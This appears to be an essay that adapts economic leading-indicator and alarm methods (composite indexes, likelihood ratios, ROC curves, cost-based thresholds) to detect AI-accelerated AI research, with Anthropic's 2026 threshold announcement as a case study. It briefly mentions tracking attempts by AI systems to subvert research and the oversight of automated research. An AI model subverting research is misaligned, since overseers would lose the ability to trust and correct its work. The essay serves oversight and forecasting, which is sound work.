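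Economists still use both kinds of weight. In *Two New Indexes Offer a Broad View of Economic Activity*, Orr, Rich and Rosen (1999) built coincident indexes for the New York region using both the simple method and Stock and Watson's. When the two methods disagree, an analyst at least learns that the result depends on the weights.

### Components for AI research

A leading index for AI research should cover the early steps in the expected sequence: ability, use, and the reallocation of people and compute. For ability, it could include METR's time horizon and TasteVal's measure of how efficiently models choose experiments. For use, it could include the share of open-ended staff tasks that AI completes without correction. Chan and colleagues propose that companies list which actions their AI systems may take at each level of human approval. An analyst could then count how many actions, such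 as starting a large experiment, no longer need a person's approval. For reallocation, the best candidates are the time researchers spend directing and checking AI, and the compute a company's own agents use per researcher.

The pace of progress belongs in a separate coincident index, which is where the Conference Board puts payroll employment. Including it in the leading index would make that index look more accurate than it is, because the index would partly contain the event it is meant to predict. Chan and colleagues also propose tracking defects in AI-generated work and attempts by AI systems to subvert research. Those figures matter a great deal for safety, but they measure how well people oversee automated research more than how much research AI has taken over.

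Nearly all of these series rise all the time, so a diffusion index that counted rises would stay close to 100. The index should instead measure whether each series is growing faster than it used to:

score = (recent growth − earlier growth) / usual variation in growth.

When time horizons doubled every seven months, they grew by 0.86 doublings in half a year. At 3.6 months per doubling, they grow by 1.67. If half-yearly growth previously had a standard deviation of 0.4, the score is about 2, meaning that growth is about two standard deviations above its earlier rate. The diffusion index is then the share of components whose growth is clearly above its earlier rate.

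Growth in this formula has to be measured in doublings, or logarithms, because the symmetric percentage change understates large changes. It gives 67% for one doubling but only 120% for two. Success rates and other percentages can't keep doubling, so it is better to convert them to odds. A rise from 80% to 90% takes the odds from 4 to 9, which is more than one doubling.

A saturated benchmark can dominate the index. If series C in the earlier example reached its ceiling and its standard deviation fell from 4 to 0.25, the Conference Board's formula would raise its weight from 14% to 73%, even though the series could no longer rise. Using a fixed standard deviation from an earlier period prevents this, but the analyst still has to replace the benchmark.

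The Conference Board replaced three of the ten components of its leading index in 2012. For one of them, it kept the money supply for the years before 1990 and used a new credit index from then on. An AI index could join old and new benchmarks in the same way, following a rule set beforehand, such as replacing any test on which the best model scores above 90%. Without such a rule, an analyst could choose the replacement that made the index's past record look best.

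Epoch AI's capabilities index reduces the need for replacements by putting 41 benchmarks on one scale. But Epoch AI notes that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its own field. A model built only to do AI research might hardly affect the index.

Monthly changes would be of little use because models come out at irregular intervals. It makes more sense to record the best model available at the end of each quarter and measure growth over the past two to four quarters. When a component's data are late, the Conference Board often fills the gap with an estimate based on that component's past. Such an estimate would hide an acceleration by extending the old trend. Publishers of an AI index should instead leave the missing component out, rescale the other weights and state how many components remain.

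### Weights without past events

Stock and Watson could estimate weights with only four recessions because they were forecasting growth in every month. An analyst could likewise fit weights to later growth in a capabilities index. But the four years from 2023 to 2026 contain only eight non-overlapping half-year periods, and several of the proposed series don't go back to 2023. With six components, the analyst would estimate six weights and a constant from at most eight observations, so almost any six series would appear to fit. Most of the data would also come from a time when AI contributed little to research.

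Equal weights don't need to be fitted. Once each series is converted to a score, equal weighting amounts to the Conference Board's method, because the score already divides by volatility. The index still depends on how the analyst groups the series. If it has five benchmarks and one measure of staff time, it mostly measures benchmark performance, so it is better to give ability, use and reallocation a third of the weight each and divide each third among its components.

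Experts could set the weights instead, perhaps by dividing 100 points among the signals. They could then give more weight to a signal backed by a strong causal argument. However, nobody could later show that an expert had given a signal too many points, so there would be no way to learn which experts set weights well.

A better question for experts is how likely a signal would be in the year before the event, and how likely in any other year. The ratio of the two answers is the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule gives

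new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

Suppose the chance that progress will double within a year is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. A signal that appears before 60% of such events and in 20% of other years has a likelihood ratio of 3. If it appears, the odds become 3 to 9 and the probability rises to 25%. If it doesn't, the likelihood ratio is 40/80, or 0.5, and the probability falls to about 5%. A composite index gives no such probability. An evaluator can also compare the experts' answers with what happened once enough time has passed, at least for the years without an event.

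But the answers may differ greatly. In METR's 2025 pilot survey, the changes in the median forecasts imply that superforecasters treated news of AI beating human researchers at month-long projects as fairly strong evidence of a coming threefold acceleration (a likelihood ratio of roughly 2.5), while AI experts treated it as almost no evidence (1.03). Anyone using this method should publish the range of results instead of averaging them.

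Equal weights seem the best choice for a first index. They are crude, but they require only existing data, and Stock and Watson's experience suggests that more elaborate weights would add little. Likelihood ratios are more useful for working out what a reading implies, if the analyst accounts for overlap between signals.

### When signals overlap

Multiplying likelihood ratios is correct only if the signals are independent once we know whether the event is coming. Three benchmarks that all jump when one new model appears are clearly not independent. Suppose the event starts with a 10% chance, and a jump in any one benchmark has a likelihood ratio of 3 by itself. Suppose also that once one benchmark has jumped, each of the others follows 90% of the time if the event is coming and 75% of the time if it isn't. Each additional jump then has a ratio of only 1.2, so all three jumps raise the chance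 of the event to about 32%. Treating them as independent would raise it to 75%.

| Relationship between the three benchmarks | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability of the event |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 | 75% |
| Partly overlapping | 3 × 1.2 × 1.2 = 4.3 | 32% |
| Identical | 3 | 25% |

An analyst who treated the overlapping benchmarks as independent would report that the event was likely, when its probability given the evidence was about one in three.

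Real benchmarks overlap heavily. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between those in different categories. If *n* equally noisy signals have an average correlation of *ρ*, their average is only as precise as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent signals. With a correlation of 0.68, ten benchmarks are worth 1.4 independent ones, and even a thousand would be worth less than 1.5.

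These correlations overstate the problem to some extent. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, so the general trend alone makes benchmark scores correlate. An acceleration index removes that trend, and the remaining variation may be less correlated. But the trend probably doesn't explain all of the correlation, because *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that a single underlying factor accounted for 79% of the variation in scores even in a snapshot of frontier models. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), however, reports a correlation of only 0.04 between a coding test and a test of difficult general knowledge, though its correlations are based on small numbers of models.

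Most benchmarks also share a bias towards tasks with checkable answers, and averaging them doesn't remove it. Epoch AI warns that progress on other tasks may not have sped up as much. If so, ten benchmarks could all show an acceleration even if there was little in the parts of research that rely on judgement.

The remedy is to combine similar signals first and give the whole group one likelihood ratio. The ratio for a second group should then take the first into account. For example, if benchmark scores have already jumped, experts should estimate how much more they would learn from a fall in the time researchers spend writing code. They could learn a lot, because high scores often don't change how people work.

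### A table of separate signals

An index can give the same reading for very different situations. If one of five components scores 3 and the others score 0, the average is 0.6, the same as if all five scored 0.6. The single high score might come from a model tuned to one benchmark, while five moderate scores would suggest that automation was spreading. A government would want to investigate the benchmark in the first case and might start preparing for automation in the second.

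Some signals also matter mainly in combination. Chan and colleagues give the example of companies using AI for more high-stakes decisions while defects in AI-generated work increase. Either change might be harmless alone, but together they would be a serious concern. Adding them to four other series in one index would hide the connection.

A table keeps these differences visible. The one below uses the latest public figures.

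| Step | Signal | Latest figure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Time horizon of public models | 27 hours (November 2026) | Doubling every 3.6 months, previously 7 |
| Ability | Efficiency in choosing experiments | 2.3 times the best experts (October 2026) | Doubling every 3 months, previously 14 |
| Use | Open-ended staff tasks completed without correction at Anthropic | 76% (May 2026) | Up 50 percentage points in six months |
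| Reallocation | Researchers' time spent directing and checking AI | Not public | Unknown |
| Reallocation | Internal inference per researcher | Not public | Unknown |
| Pace (coincident) | Progress at Anthropic | About twice the earlier pace (November 2026) | Could be 1.3 or 3 times |

A single index would have to leave out both reallocation rows, and two of its three remaining components would measure ability. Readers of the table can see that gap, and can also see that the figure for use comes from one company and was already six months old in November.

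A single number does have advantages. A company might let an auditor publish an index based on confidential data when it would refuse to release the components. Fixed weights also make it harder for people to pick whichever row of the table supports what they already believe. It is probably best to publish the table as the main product, with an equally weighted index and a diffusion index underneath, and to fix the method in advance.

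Whether the signals are shown in a table or combined into an index, the level that should prompt action has to be set separately. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that Anthropic already reports separate figures on staff productivity, AI's role in development and the oversight of its agents, but has not proposed a level at which any of them would trigger limits.

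## Setting the alarm and counting false alarms

To turn an index into an alarm, someone has to choose a threshold and a period. A government might sound the alarm whenever its index of AI research signals passes 2, and expect the event within two years. Once two years have passed since a given month, that month can be placed in one of four cells, depending on whether the alarm sounded and whether the event followed.

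| | Event within the period | No event within the period |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | A: correct alarm | B: false alarm |
| No alarm | C: missed event | D: correct silence |

Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart (1998), in *Leading indicators of currency crises*, designed a warning system around these four cells. An indicator gave a signal when it passed its threshold, and the signal counted as correct if a currency crisis began within 24 months. They graded each indicator by its noise-to-signal ratio,

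noise-to-signal ratio = [B / (B + D)] / [A / (A + C)].

The ratio's numerator is the false positive rate, the share of quiet months in which the alarm sounded. Its denominator is the true positive rate, the share of pre-crisis months in which it sounded. An indicator with no connection to crises would score about 1, and lower is better. The ratio is the inverse of the likelihood ratio, so a score of 0.25 means an alarm is four times as likely in a pre-crisis month as in a quiet one.

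In *Are Currency Crises Predictable?*, Berg and Pattillo (1999) tested the system on later crises, including the Asian crisis of 1997. They estimated each country's probability of a crisis from a weighted sum of the indicators, and tried two alarm thresholds. The last column of the table follows from their counts.

| Threshold | Pre-crisis months with an alarm | Quiet months with an alarm | Alarms followed by a crisis | Noise-to-signal ratio |
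|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 31 of 122 | 52 of 338 | 31 of 83 (37%) | 0.61 |
| 50% | 5 of 122 | 1 of 338 | 5 of 6 (83%) | 0.07 |

With the lower threshold, the alarm missed three quarters of the pre-crisis months, and 63% of alarms were false. It still carried some information, since crises followed only 24% of the months without an alarm. The higher threshold had a far better (lower) noise-to-signal ratio, but its alarm sounded only six times and missed 96% of the pre-crisis months. Kaminsky and colleagues set each indicator's threshold where this ratio was lowest, which can produce an alarm that rarely sounds.

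### Comparing thresholds with an ROC curve

An analyst can avoid committing to one threshold by plotting all of them. *Evaluating the Classification of Economic Activity into Recessions and Expansions* (Berge and Jordà, 2011) does this for recessions with the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, a tool from signal detection that medical researchers use to assess diagnostic tests. Each threshold is one point on the graph, higher if the alarm catches more recession months and further to the right if it gives more false alarms (Econbrowser, *Receiver operating characteristics curve*). Loosening the threshold moves the point up and to the right.

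The area under the curve (AUC) summarises the whole plot as the probability that a randomly chosen reading from before an event is higher than a randomly chosen reading from a quiet period. An index that is no better than chance scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1. Suppose an index stood at 7 and 4 before two events, and at 5, 3 and 2 in three quiet periods. The pre-event reading is higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.83.

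An indicator's AUC depends on how far ahead it is used to predict. Kelley (2019), in *Which leading indicators have done better at signaling past recessions?*, found that the Conference Board's leading index had an AUC of 0.97 one to three months ahead. The yield spread, the gap between ten-year and three-month interest rates, did better at long range, with an AUC of 0.89 at 14 months and 0.75 at 24. Berge and Jordà (2010), in *Future Recession Risks*, had reported that the leading index was no better than chance beyond 10 months, whereas Kelley's figures for 10 to 13 months are at least 0.84. One possible reason for the difference is that Kelley used a later version of the index, in which the Board had replaced three components.

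Most alarms can be false even when the AUC is high. Only 12% of months since 1971 have been in recession, so someone who never predicted one would be right 88% of the time. The table gives Kelley's results for predicting recessions 12 months ahead with the yield spread, and nine months ahead with an index that counts how many of 17 indicators have passed their own thresholds. The final column combines his rates with the 12% figure.

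| Alarm sounds when | Recession months caught | Expansion months with an alarm | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield spread is below 0 | 57% | 5% | 61% |
| Yield spread is below 0.94 points | 88% | 19% | 39% |
| Half of the indicators have passed | 83% | 15% | 43% |
| 80% of the indicators have passed | 26% | 3% | 54% |

Kelley's main rule is to choose the threshold with the largest gap between the true and false positive rates. For the yield spread, that threshold is 0.94. Most of the resulting alarms are false, because there are so many quiet months that false alarms in 19% of them outnumber correct alarms in 88% of the other months. Lahiri and Yang argue that ROC curves can exaggerate the yield spread's value for this reason, and they instead plot the share of alarms that are correct.

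### False alarms in the economic record

The Conference Board turns its leading index into an alarm with a rule based on the duration, depth and diffusion of a decline. The version in *Leading Economic Index for the US Declined in Both October and November* (2026) signals a recession when the index has fallen over six months at an annual rate of more than 4.3% and the diffusion index is 50 or lower, meaning weakness is widespread among the components. If only the diffusion condition holds, the Board shows a milder warning.

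By August 2023 the index had been falling for nearly a year and a half. It had lost 3.8% in the latest six months, or about 7.5% at an annual rate. The Board's *LEI for the U.S. Fell Again in August* (2023) reported that the index was still signalling a recession, and forecast a brief, mild contraction. The rule signalled a recession again in September 2024, although the Board's *Leading Economic Index (LEI) for the US Declined in September* added that the economy might only slow. No recession came, and output grew at an annual rate of 4.4% in the third quarter of 2025. By that autumn the signal had gone.

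The Board's coincident index gave a better picture. It rose by 0.8% in the six months to August 2023, and all four of its components improved that month. This is a good reason to publish a coincident index of AI progress next to any alarm, so that people can see whether the event has begun. Counting by episode might give one false alarm between 2022 and 2024, while counting by month would give many. Whoever runs an AI alarm should choose how to count before the first alarm sounds.

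The yield curve failed in the same years. The curve is inverted when short-term interest rates are above long-term ones, and Berge and Jordà noted in 2010 that an inversion had preceded each of the last seven recessions. *Evaluating a Leading Indicator* found that the yield spread predicted every recession but also gave many false signals. The curve inverted in 2022 and was still inverted in September 2024. The yield curve and the leading index therefore agreed, but their agreement was weaker evidence than it looked because an interest-rate spread is one of the index's ten components.

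Ignoring an indicator can cause a false alarm too. In 2010, using all ten components, Berge and Jordà put the chance of a recession at no more than 30% at any time in the next two years. They suspected that the yield spread was misleading, because the Federal Reserve had cut short-term rates almost to zero and the Greek debt crisis had pushed investors into American bonds. Without the spread, the probability rose above 50% for the last six months of the period. In an update also called *Future Recession Risks*, Berge, Elias and Jordà (2011) again left out the spread, added foreign data and put the probability for early 2012 above 50%. No recession followed. One outcome can't show that a forecast of slightly over 50% was wrong, but the yield spread turned out to be the better guide.

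### Data as they stood at the time

Most of these grades come from revised data, which nobody had when the alarm needed to sound. Diebold and Rudebusch (1991), in *Forecasting Output with the Composite Leading Index*, repeated the test with real-time data (the provisional figures available each month) and found "a substantial deterioration of forecasting performance". The revised index helped predict industrial production, but the index as first published did not. They suspected that the people who maintained the index had chosen components that fitted past recessions.

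McGuckin and Ozyildirim replied for the Conference Board in *Real-Time Tests of the Leading Economic Index* (2003). They forecast growth in the coincident index up to six months ahead and found that the leading index improved on forecasts from past growth alone, even in real time. They attributed most changes in the index's components to better statistics, but acknowledged that the component list adopted in 1996 removed two false signals from the index's history. A test that uses the 1996 list therefore misses two false alarms that the index gave at the time.

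Heij, van Dijk and Groenen (2009) complicated both findings. They could forecast industrial production in real time from the leading indicators, contrary to Diebold and Rudebusch's finding. But for the coincident index, forecasts from the leading indicators were not significantly more accurate than simple forecasts from the coincident index's own past. The leading index's usefulness in real time seems to depend on what is being forecast and on the method.

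AI measures also change after publication. When METR changed its tasks, its estimate of the doubling time for time horizons fell from 165 days to 131. An alarm set to sound below 150 days would therefore have sounded only with the new tasks, even though the models were the same. Similarly, adding a benchmark to a capabilities index can shift the estimated scores of old models. The publisher of an AI index should therefore save a dated copy of every input each quarter and grade the alarm only on those copies.

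### How often an AI alarm would be correct

Suppose the event has a 5% chance of beginning in any quarter, and an alarm for the coming quarter has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 15%, similar to Kelley's index at its lower threshold. The expected results over 2,000 such quarters would be as follows.

| | Event | No event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 80 | 285 | 365 |
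| No alarm | 20 | 1,615 | 1,635 |

Only 80 of the 365 alarms, or 22%, are correct. An alarm still raises the probability of the event from 5% to 22%, and silence lowers it to about 1%. For half the alarms to be correct at the same true positive rate, the alarm would have to sound in only about 4% of quiet quarters.

Financial crises show the same effect. *Early Warning System* (Reinhart, Goldstein and Kaminsky, 2000) covers 87 currency crises and 29 banking crises in 25 countries. Stock prices had a noise-to-signal ratio of 0.46 for both kinds of crisis. But a currency crisis followed 48% of the signals and a banking crisis only 23%, because banking crises were much rarer.

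An alarm looks more reliable when it covers a longer period. If the event has a 5% chance of happening each quarter, it has a 34% chance of happening within two years. An alarm that kept the same true and false positive rates over two years would be correct in 73% of its warnings. The improvement would come entirely from the event being more likely over the longer period, so the warnings would be no more useful to a government that needed to know whether it had three months or two years.

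Another option is to wait for confirmation by requiring the alarm to sound in two consecutive quarters. If errors in one quarter were unrelated to errors in the next, the true positive rate would fall to 64% and the false positive rate to about 2%, so about 60% of alarms would be correct. In practice, errors persist because an index that measures growth over four quarters carries the effect of one unusual model for a year. The second quarter would therefore often repeat the first quarter's mistake. Waiting would also shorten the notice by three months.

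### What a short record can establish

These calculations assume that someone knows the alarm's error rates. Suppose an AI alarm has been running for eight quarters, with no event and no false alarm. If the false positive rate is *f* and the quarters are independent, the chance of such a record is (1 − *f*)^8. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that the record allows at 95% confidence:

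*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/8) ≈ 31%.

If the false positive rate were actually 31%, only 12% of alarms would be correct in the earlier example. Lowering the upper limit on that rate to 15% would take 19 quarters without a false alarm, and lowering it to 4% would take 74, or more than 18 years. Overlapping readings provide less evidence. An index of growth over half a year has only four separate readings in eight quarters, and four readings without a false alarm are consistent with a false positive rate of up to 53%.

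The record of successes would be even shorter. An alarm that sounded before the only event so far could have a true positive rate as low as 5%. If it sounded before each of the first three events, that lower limit would rise only to 37%.

Analysts also have to wait until the period is over to grade an alarm. Berg and Pattillo point out that an analyst who wanted to predict crises in April 1997 could set thresholds only with data up to April 1995, because nobody yet knew whether later signals would prove correct. With a two-year period, an analyst in December 2026 could fully grade AI alarms only up to December 2024, before AI did much of the research. A six-month period would move that limit to June 2026, but any warning that came more than six months ahead would count as false.

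### The costs of the two errors

An alarm that is wrong four times out of five may be worth having if false alarms are cheap. Jordà (2013), in *Assessing the Historical Role of Credit*, shows how to choose a threshold from the costs. Let *F* be the cost of acting when no event comes, and *M* the cost of a missed event, meaning the net benefit that timely action would have brought. Acting is worthwhile when the probability of the event is greater than

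*F* / (*F* + *M*).

When the alarm sounds, the probability of the event is 22%, and acting is worthwhile if a missed event does more than about 3.6 times as much harm as a false alarm. When the alarm is silent, the probability is about 1%, and acting is worthwhile only if that ratio is above about 81. The alarm therefore affects the decision only if the ratio is between 3.6 and 81. The government should ignore the alarm if the ratio is lower and act without waiting for one if it is higher.

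The costs also determine how loose the threshold should be. In Jordà's framework, the best threshold is the point on the ROC curve where

extra true positives / extra false positives = ((1 − *π*) / *π*) × (*F* / *M*).

Both terms on the left are in percentage points, and *π* is the base rate, the share of periods in which the event occurs. With a base rate of 5%, the first factor on the right is 19. Suppose a stricter version of the AI alarm catches 40% of events and sounds in 3% of quiet quarters. Switching from the stricter version to the original raises the true positive rate by 40 points and the false positive rate by 12, a ratio of 3.3. The switch is worthwhile if a missed event costs more than 5.7 times as much as a false alarm.

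Kelley's main rule maximises the gap between the two rates, which gives a percentage point of each equal value. By the formula, this is the best rule only when *M*/*F* equals (1 − *π*)/*π*. For recessions, which fill 12% of months, that means treating a missed recession month as about seven times as bad as a false alarm. For an event with a 5% chance per quarter, the ratio would be 19. Someone could adopt the rule as a neutral technical choice without noticing that it assumes a particular ratio.

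Nobody has good estimates of how much harm false alarms and missed events would do in AI research. A false alarm might delay a useful model, take safety staff away from other work or give a competitor an advantage. It also makes people more likely to ignore a later, correct alarm. A missed event might leave a company with models whose dangerous abilities it hadn't tested. A company that sets its own threshold has an incentive to set it too high, because it bears most of the losses from a delay, while outsiders would bear much of the harm from poor preparation.

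### Graded alerts

The cost ratio depends on the action as well as the event. Asking a laboratory for extra data costs little if nothing happens, but slowing development could cost billions. The ratios in this table are invented, but they show how the same probability estimate could justify some actions and not others.

| Action | Cost of a missed event relative to a false alarm | Probability needed |
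|---|---|---|
| Collect confidential weekly data | 30 | 3% |
| Strengthen security and staff an emergency team | 5 | 17% |
| Slow development | 2 | 33% |

With these ratios, the base rate of 5% already justifies collecting the data. An alarm that raised the probability to 22% would justify the second action but not the third. A single threshold would make a government either too cautious about the first action or too drastic about the last.

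Doctors often use bands of this kind. In a comment on Econbrowser, Jordà gave the example of a blood test for prostate cancer, in which readings up to 4 nanograms per millilitre were normal, those above 10 were high and those between were intermediate. Sending everyone above 4 for a biopsy would put many healthy patients through the procedure, while waiting for 10 would miss some cancers. The Conference Board's milder warning works similarly. In February 2025, the Board reported widespread weakness among the index's components, which triggered the warning, but the index was falling too slowly to signal a recession.

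Each level of a graded alert needs its own track record, and there is hardly enough data to test one level. People may also learn to ignore the lowest level if it is nearly always on. But graded alerts make errors less harmful, because a false alarm at the lowest level would lead only to more data collection, which would help decide whether to raise the alert level.

An alert is harder to grade once people act on it. Berg and Pattillo note that a government might respond to a signal and prevent the crisis, which makes a useful warning look false. *Early Warning Systems for Currency Crises with Real-Time Data* raises the opposite possibility, that investors react to a warning and cause the crisis. Similarly, after an AI alarm, a laboratory might slow down, or its competitors might hurry in response. Analysts should therefore record what companies and governments did after each alert, and separately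 grade the alerts that prompted a major response.

### Borrowing other histories

Economists often pool countries to make up for a shortage of events. Kaminsky and colleagues used one percentile threshold for every country, such as the top 20% of that country's own past credit growth. The same percentile could mean 10% growth in one country and 40% in another. An analyst could compare AI laboratories in this way even if each measured internal inference differently. But with eight quarterly observations per laboratory, the top 10% would be less than one observation, so the percentiles would have to be crude.

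If five laboratories each had eight quiet quarters with no false alarms, the 40 laboratory-quarters would lower the upper limit on the false positive rate from 31% to about 7%. This assumes that the laboratories are independent, but they hire from one another and use similar chips and the same benchmarks. With a correlation of 0.7 between them, five laboratories provide about as much information as 1.3 independent ones, and the limit falls only to about 25%.

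Countries have this problem too. Berge and colleagues cite a study of 14 advanced economies over 140 years that found five international financial crises, each hitting nine or ten of the countries. Counting each country's crises separately would give more than 45 events, but only five independent occasions to test a warning.

Pooling data from different periods can also hide changes in how well an indicator works. Jordà used data from 14 countries between 1870 and 2008 to see whether growth in bank lending could identify which recessions would involve a financial crisis. The AUC was 0.61 for the whole period, but it was 0.54 before the Second World War, hardly better than chance, and 0.82 afterwards. Including AI data from the years of simple coding assistants might similarly hide a signal that works well for agents, or make one that has stopped working look useful.

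An indicator's measured performance can depend heavily on the choice of countries and years. Reinhart and colleagues ranked stock prices second among indicators of currency crises, and their ranking barely changed when they added five countries. Berg and Pattillo used a similar method with 23 countries and data up to April 1995, but got a noise-to-signal ratio of 1.59 for stock prices, which is worse than chance. An AI indicator that did well across a handful of laboratories could easily do badly with another laboratory added.

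Other research fields could supply events that are less closely connected. METR's study of discovery rates found a sharp acceleration in cybersecurity in 2026 and a probable one in mathematics. An analyst could date these accelerations, check whether benchmark scores and researchers' use of AI rose beforehand, and count how often the same signals rose without an acceleration. This would test the general idea that AI ability and use lead to faster progress, but it would provide less information about lead times in AI research, where experiments need far more compute than a mathematical proof.

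The choice of fields can bias the results. Edison (2000), in *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?*, notes that studies usually include a country only if it has had at least one crisis. A sample of only mathematics and cybersecurity would have the same bias, since people noticed those fields because AI had changed them. The sample should also include fields such as chess programming and scheduling software, where METR found no clear acceleration. Any signal that rose in those fields would count as a false alarm. Edison's own system gave signs of trouble in Asia months before the 1997 crisis, but it frequently missed crises or predicted ones that never came.

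## A test case: Anthropic's threshold in 2026

Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met its own threshold for AI-driven acceleration. This is the best available case for testing warnings, because outsiders can date both the warnings and the announcement. But it is only one case, and Anthropic wrote the threshold, held most of the evidence and decided when to announce.

Anthropic set out its position in its August Risk Report, the system cards it releases with new models, and the prospectus for its share sale. The first version of the prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dates from 26 October. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) compares it with the amendments of 2 and 10 November. The table lists these statements and METR's review in order.

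| Date in 2026 | Document | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Risk Report, covering models up to 15 July | AI has sped up research, but not yet by a factor of two |
| Late September | System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | A speed-up of at least 1.5 times |
| 26 October | Prospectus | Anthropic might notice a significant acceleration only after it has happened |
| 2 November | First amendment | Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
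| 5 November | METR's review of the Risk Report | The July models had plausibly crossed it already, though the risk of catastrophe from them was low |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met it, but the assessment is uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amendment | Anthropic has met it, judging by its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress |

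### Two versions of the August estimate

METR read a private version of the Risk Report as well as the public one. According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one of the company's leading indicators, which Brinsa doesn't name, implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

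The difference between 1.97 and 2 times the old pace is too small to measure. If Anthropic's models used to gain 15 points a year on its capabilities index, doubling that pace would mean 30 points a year, and 1.97 times would mean about 29.6. That gap is less than half a point a year, while a single model, Claude Mythos Preview, had been 5.8 points above the trend.

The public wording was accurate about the central estimate but did not show how close it was to the threshold. If the estimate had a typical error of 20%, the chance that the true figure was above two would be about 47%, or perhaps 40% after allowing for Anthropic's belief that the estimate was too high. Under the invented cost ratios in the previous section, a 40% chance would have justified every action in the table, including slowing development. Readers of the public report would have had little reason to think the chance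 was that high.

### How all the statements can be true

The system card is about one model and the second amendment is about the pace of progress across models, so both can be correct even though they came out a day apart and seem to contradict each other. Anthropic's policy lets the company count an expected doubling of that pace as well as an observed one. Suppose the past year's models gained 27 points, against an old pace of 15, and the company expects next year's to gain 33. The observed pace is 1.8 times the old one and the expected pace is 2.2 times. Anthropic could then correctly say both that its current models fall short and that it has met the threshold.

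METR's position is also fairly modest. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the July models had not crossed the threshold. A researcher who put the chance at 40%, for example, would consider it plausible that the models had crossed it, but would still think they probably had not.

The change in the eight days between the amendments is harder to explain. At the recent pace of about 29 points a year, Anthropic's models would have improved by 0.6 points in that time, so the trend can't have changed much. The company also told TechCrunch on 2 November that its current models had not crossed the threshold (Hunt, 2026, *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A*). Anthropic seems more likely to have revised a forecast, perhaps after early results from a new model, or changed its reading of the policy. Zinner notes that Anthropic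 didn't tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR saw forecasts for a future model, but Anthropic redacted them.

### Why the evidence came late

Anthropic became more candid about its ability to detect acceleration as it revised the prospectus. In October it warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that such a delay had already occurred. It explained that much of its evidence "is derived from lagging indicators".

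If better experiments take three to six months to produce a better model, and a doubled pace takes nearly five more months to show up clearly, a company relying on benchmark trends would recognise a change in its research about eight to eleven months late. METR dates the bend in Anthropic's trend to October 2025. Anthropic publicly reported an acceleration close to the threshold ten months later, a delay about as long as the NBER takes to announce a recession.

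METR recommended in its May review that Anthropic report more leading indicators, and in August the company said that such indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of two. This doesn't contradict the prospectus, because the same measurement can lead one event and lag another. A new model that is unusually good at research tasks may be a sign that its successor will arrive early, but it is also the product of research that its developers finished months before.

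### How much notice anyone had

How much notice there was depends on when the pace of progress doubled, which is still disputed. The table compares two public statements with three possible dates. The first date is the latest by which the July models could have crossed the threshold. The second takes METR's estimate for October at face value, although the pace could have doubled before then.

| Date by which progress doubled | Risk Report, 14 August | First amendment, 2 November |
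|---|---|---|
| 15 July | At least one month late | At least three and a half months late |
| Mid-October | Two months' notice | Two and a half weeks late |
| 10 November | Three months' notice | Eight days' notice |

The August column is generous because it assumes a reader would have treated Anthropic's "not yet" as a warning. The eight days in the last row are even less meaningful. They are the time between two versions of a paragraph by the same company, and the later version relies on a forecast, so they don't measure how far any indicator led actual progress.

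METR's team started work at Anthropic on 12 August and published on 5 November, so it could have seen the private estimate up to twelve weeks before the public did. A shorter interim statement in September, giving only the estimate and its range, would have cut much of that delay.

The first explicit warning was also easy to overlook. The amendment of 2 November also contained Anthropic's third-quarter results, and *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) put those results in the headline and the new safety text at the end of the summary. METR's assessment three days later got its own headline in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Zinner found no separate announcement of the November determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

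### Which signal moved first

Code output rose first. It had more than doubled per person at Anthropic by the last quarter of 2025, too late to warn of the bend in October. However, both METR and Anthropic think factors other than AI explain much of that early speed-up. If an AI-driven doubling arrived in mid-2026, the rise in code output preceded it by at least six months.

Nobody knew what level of code output should have set off an alarm. Output kept rising in 2026, but Kwa's conversion implied that overall progress was only about 30% faster, so an analyst who relied on it would not have been alarmed.

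Other signals changed later, or became public too late to help. Models' efficiency at choosing experiments began to double much faster in December 2025, but Jaffe and Sherburn didn't publish their results until October 2026. Staff's self-reported productivity jumped in the spring, when Mythos Preview also rose above the capability trend.

The August Risk Report contains another candidate, a test called CoBench. *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz's commentary on the document, describes it as a set of problems that Anthropic's researchers had already solved, in which the model has to find the root cause. An internal model known only as Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. The comparison is slightly unfair to Mythos Preview because Anthropic left out problems that model could solve reliably.

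On the capabilities index, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, or about a month of progress. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic built it for research and didn't give it many general skills. If so, Model 2 is a real example of the specialised model whose strengths would hardly show up on a broad index. Anyone watching for automated research would have learned more from the narrow test.

CoBench also supports Anthropic's view that its models could not yet replace its researchers. The company thinks a model that could replace them would score about 85%. Measured in odds, the gap between Model 2 and 85% is 2.4 times the gap between Mythos 5 and Model 2. Still, Mowshowitz reports that substantial numbers of engineers thought models could replace junior employees within several months.

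### Forecasts made beforehand

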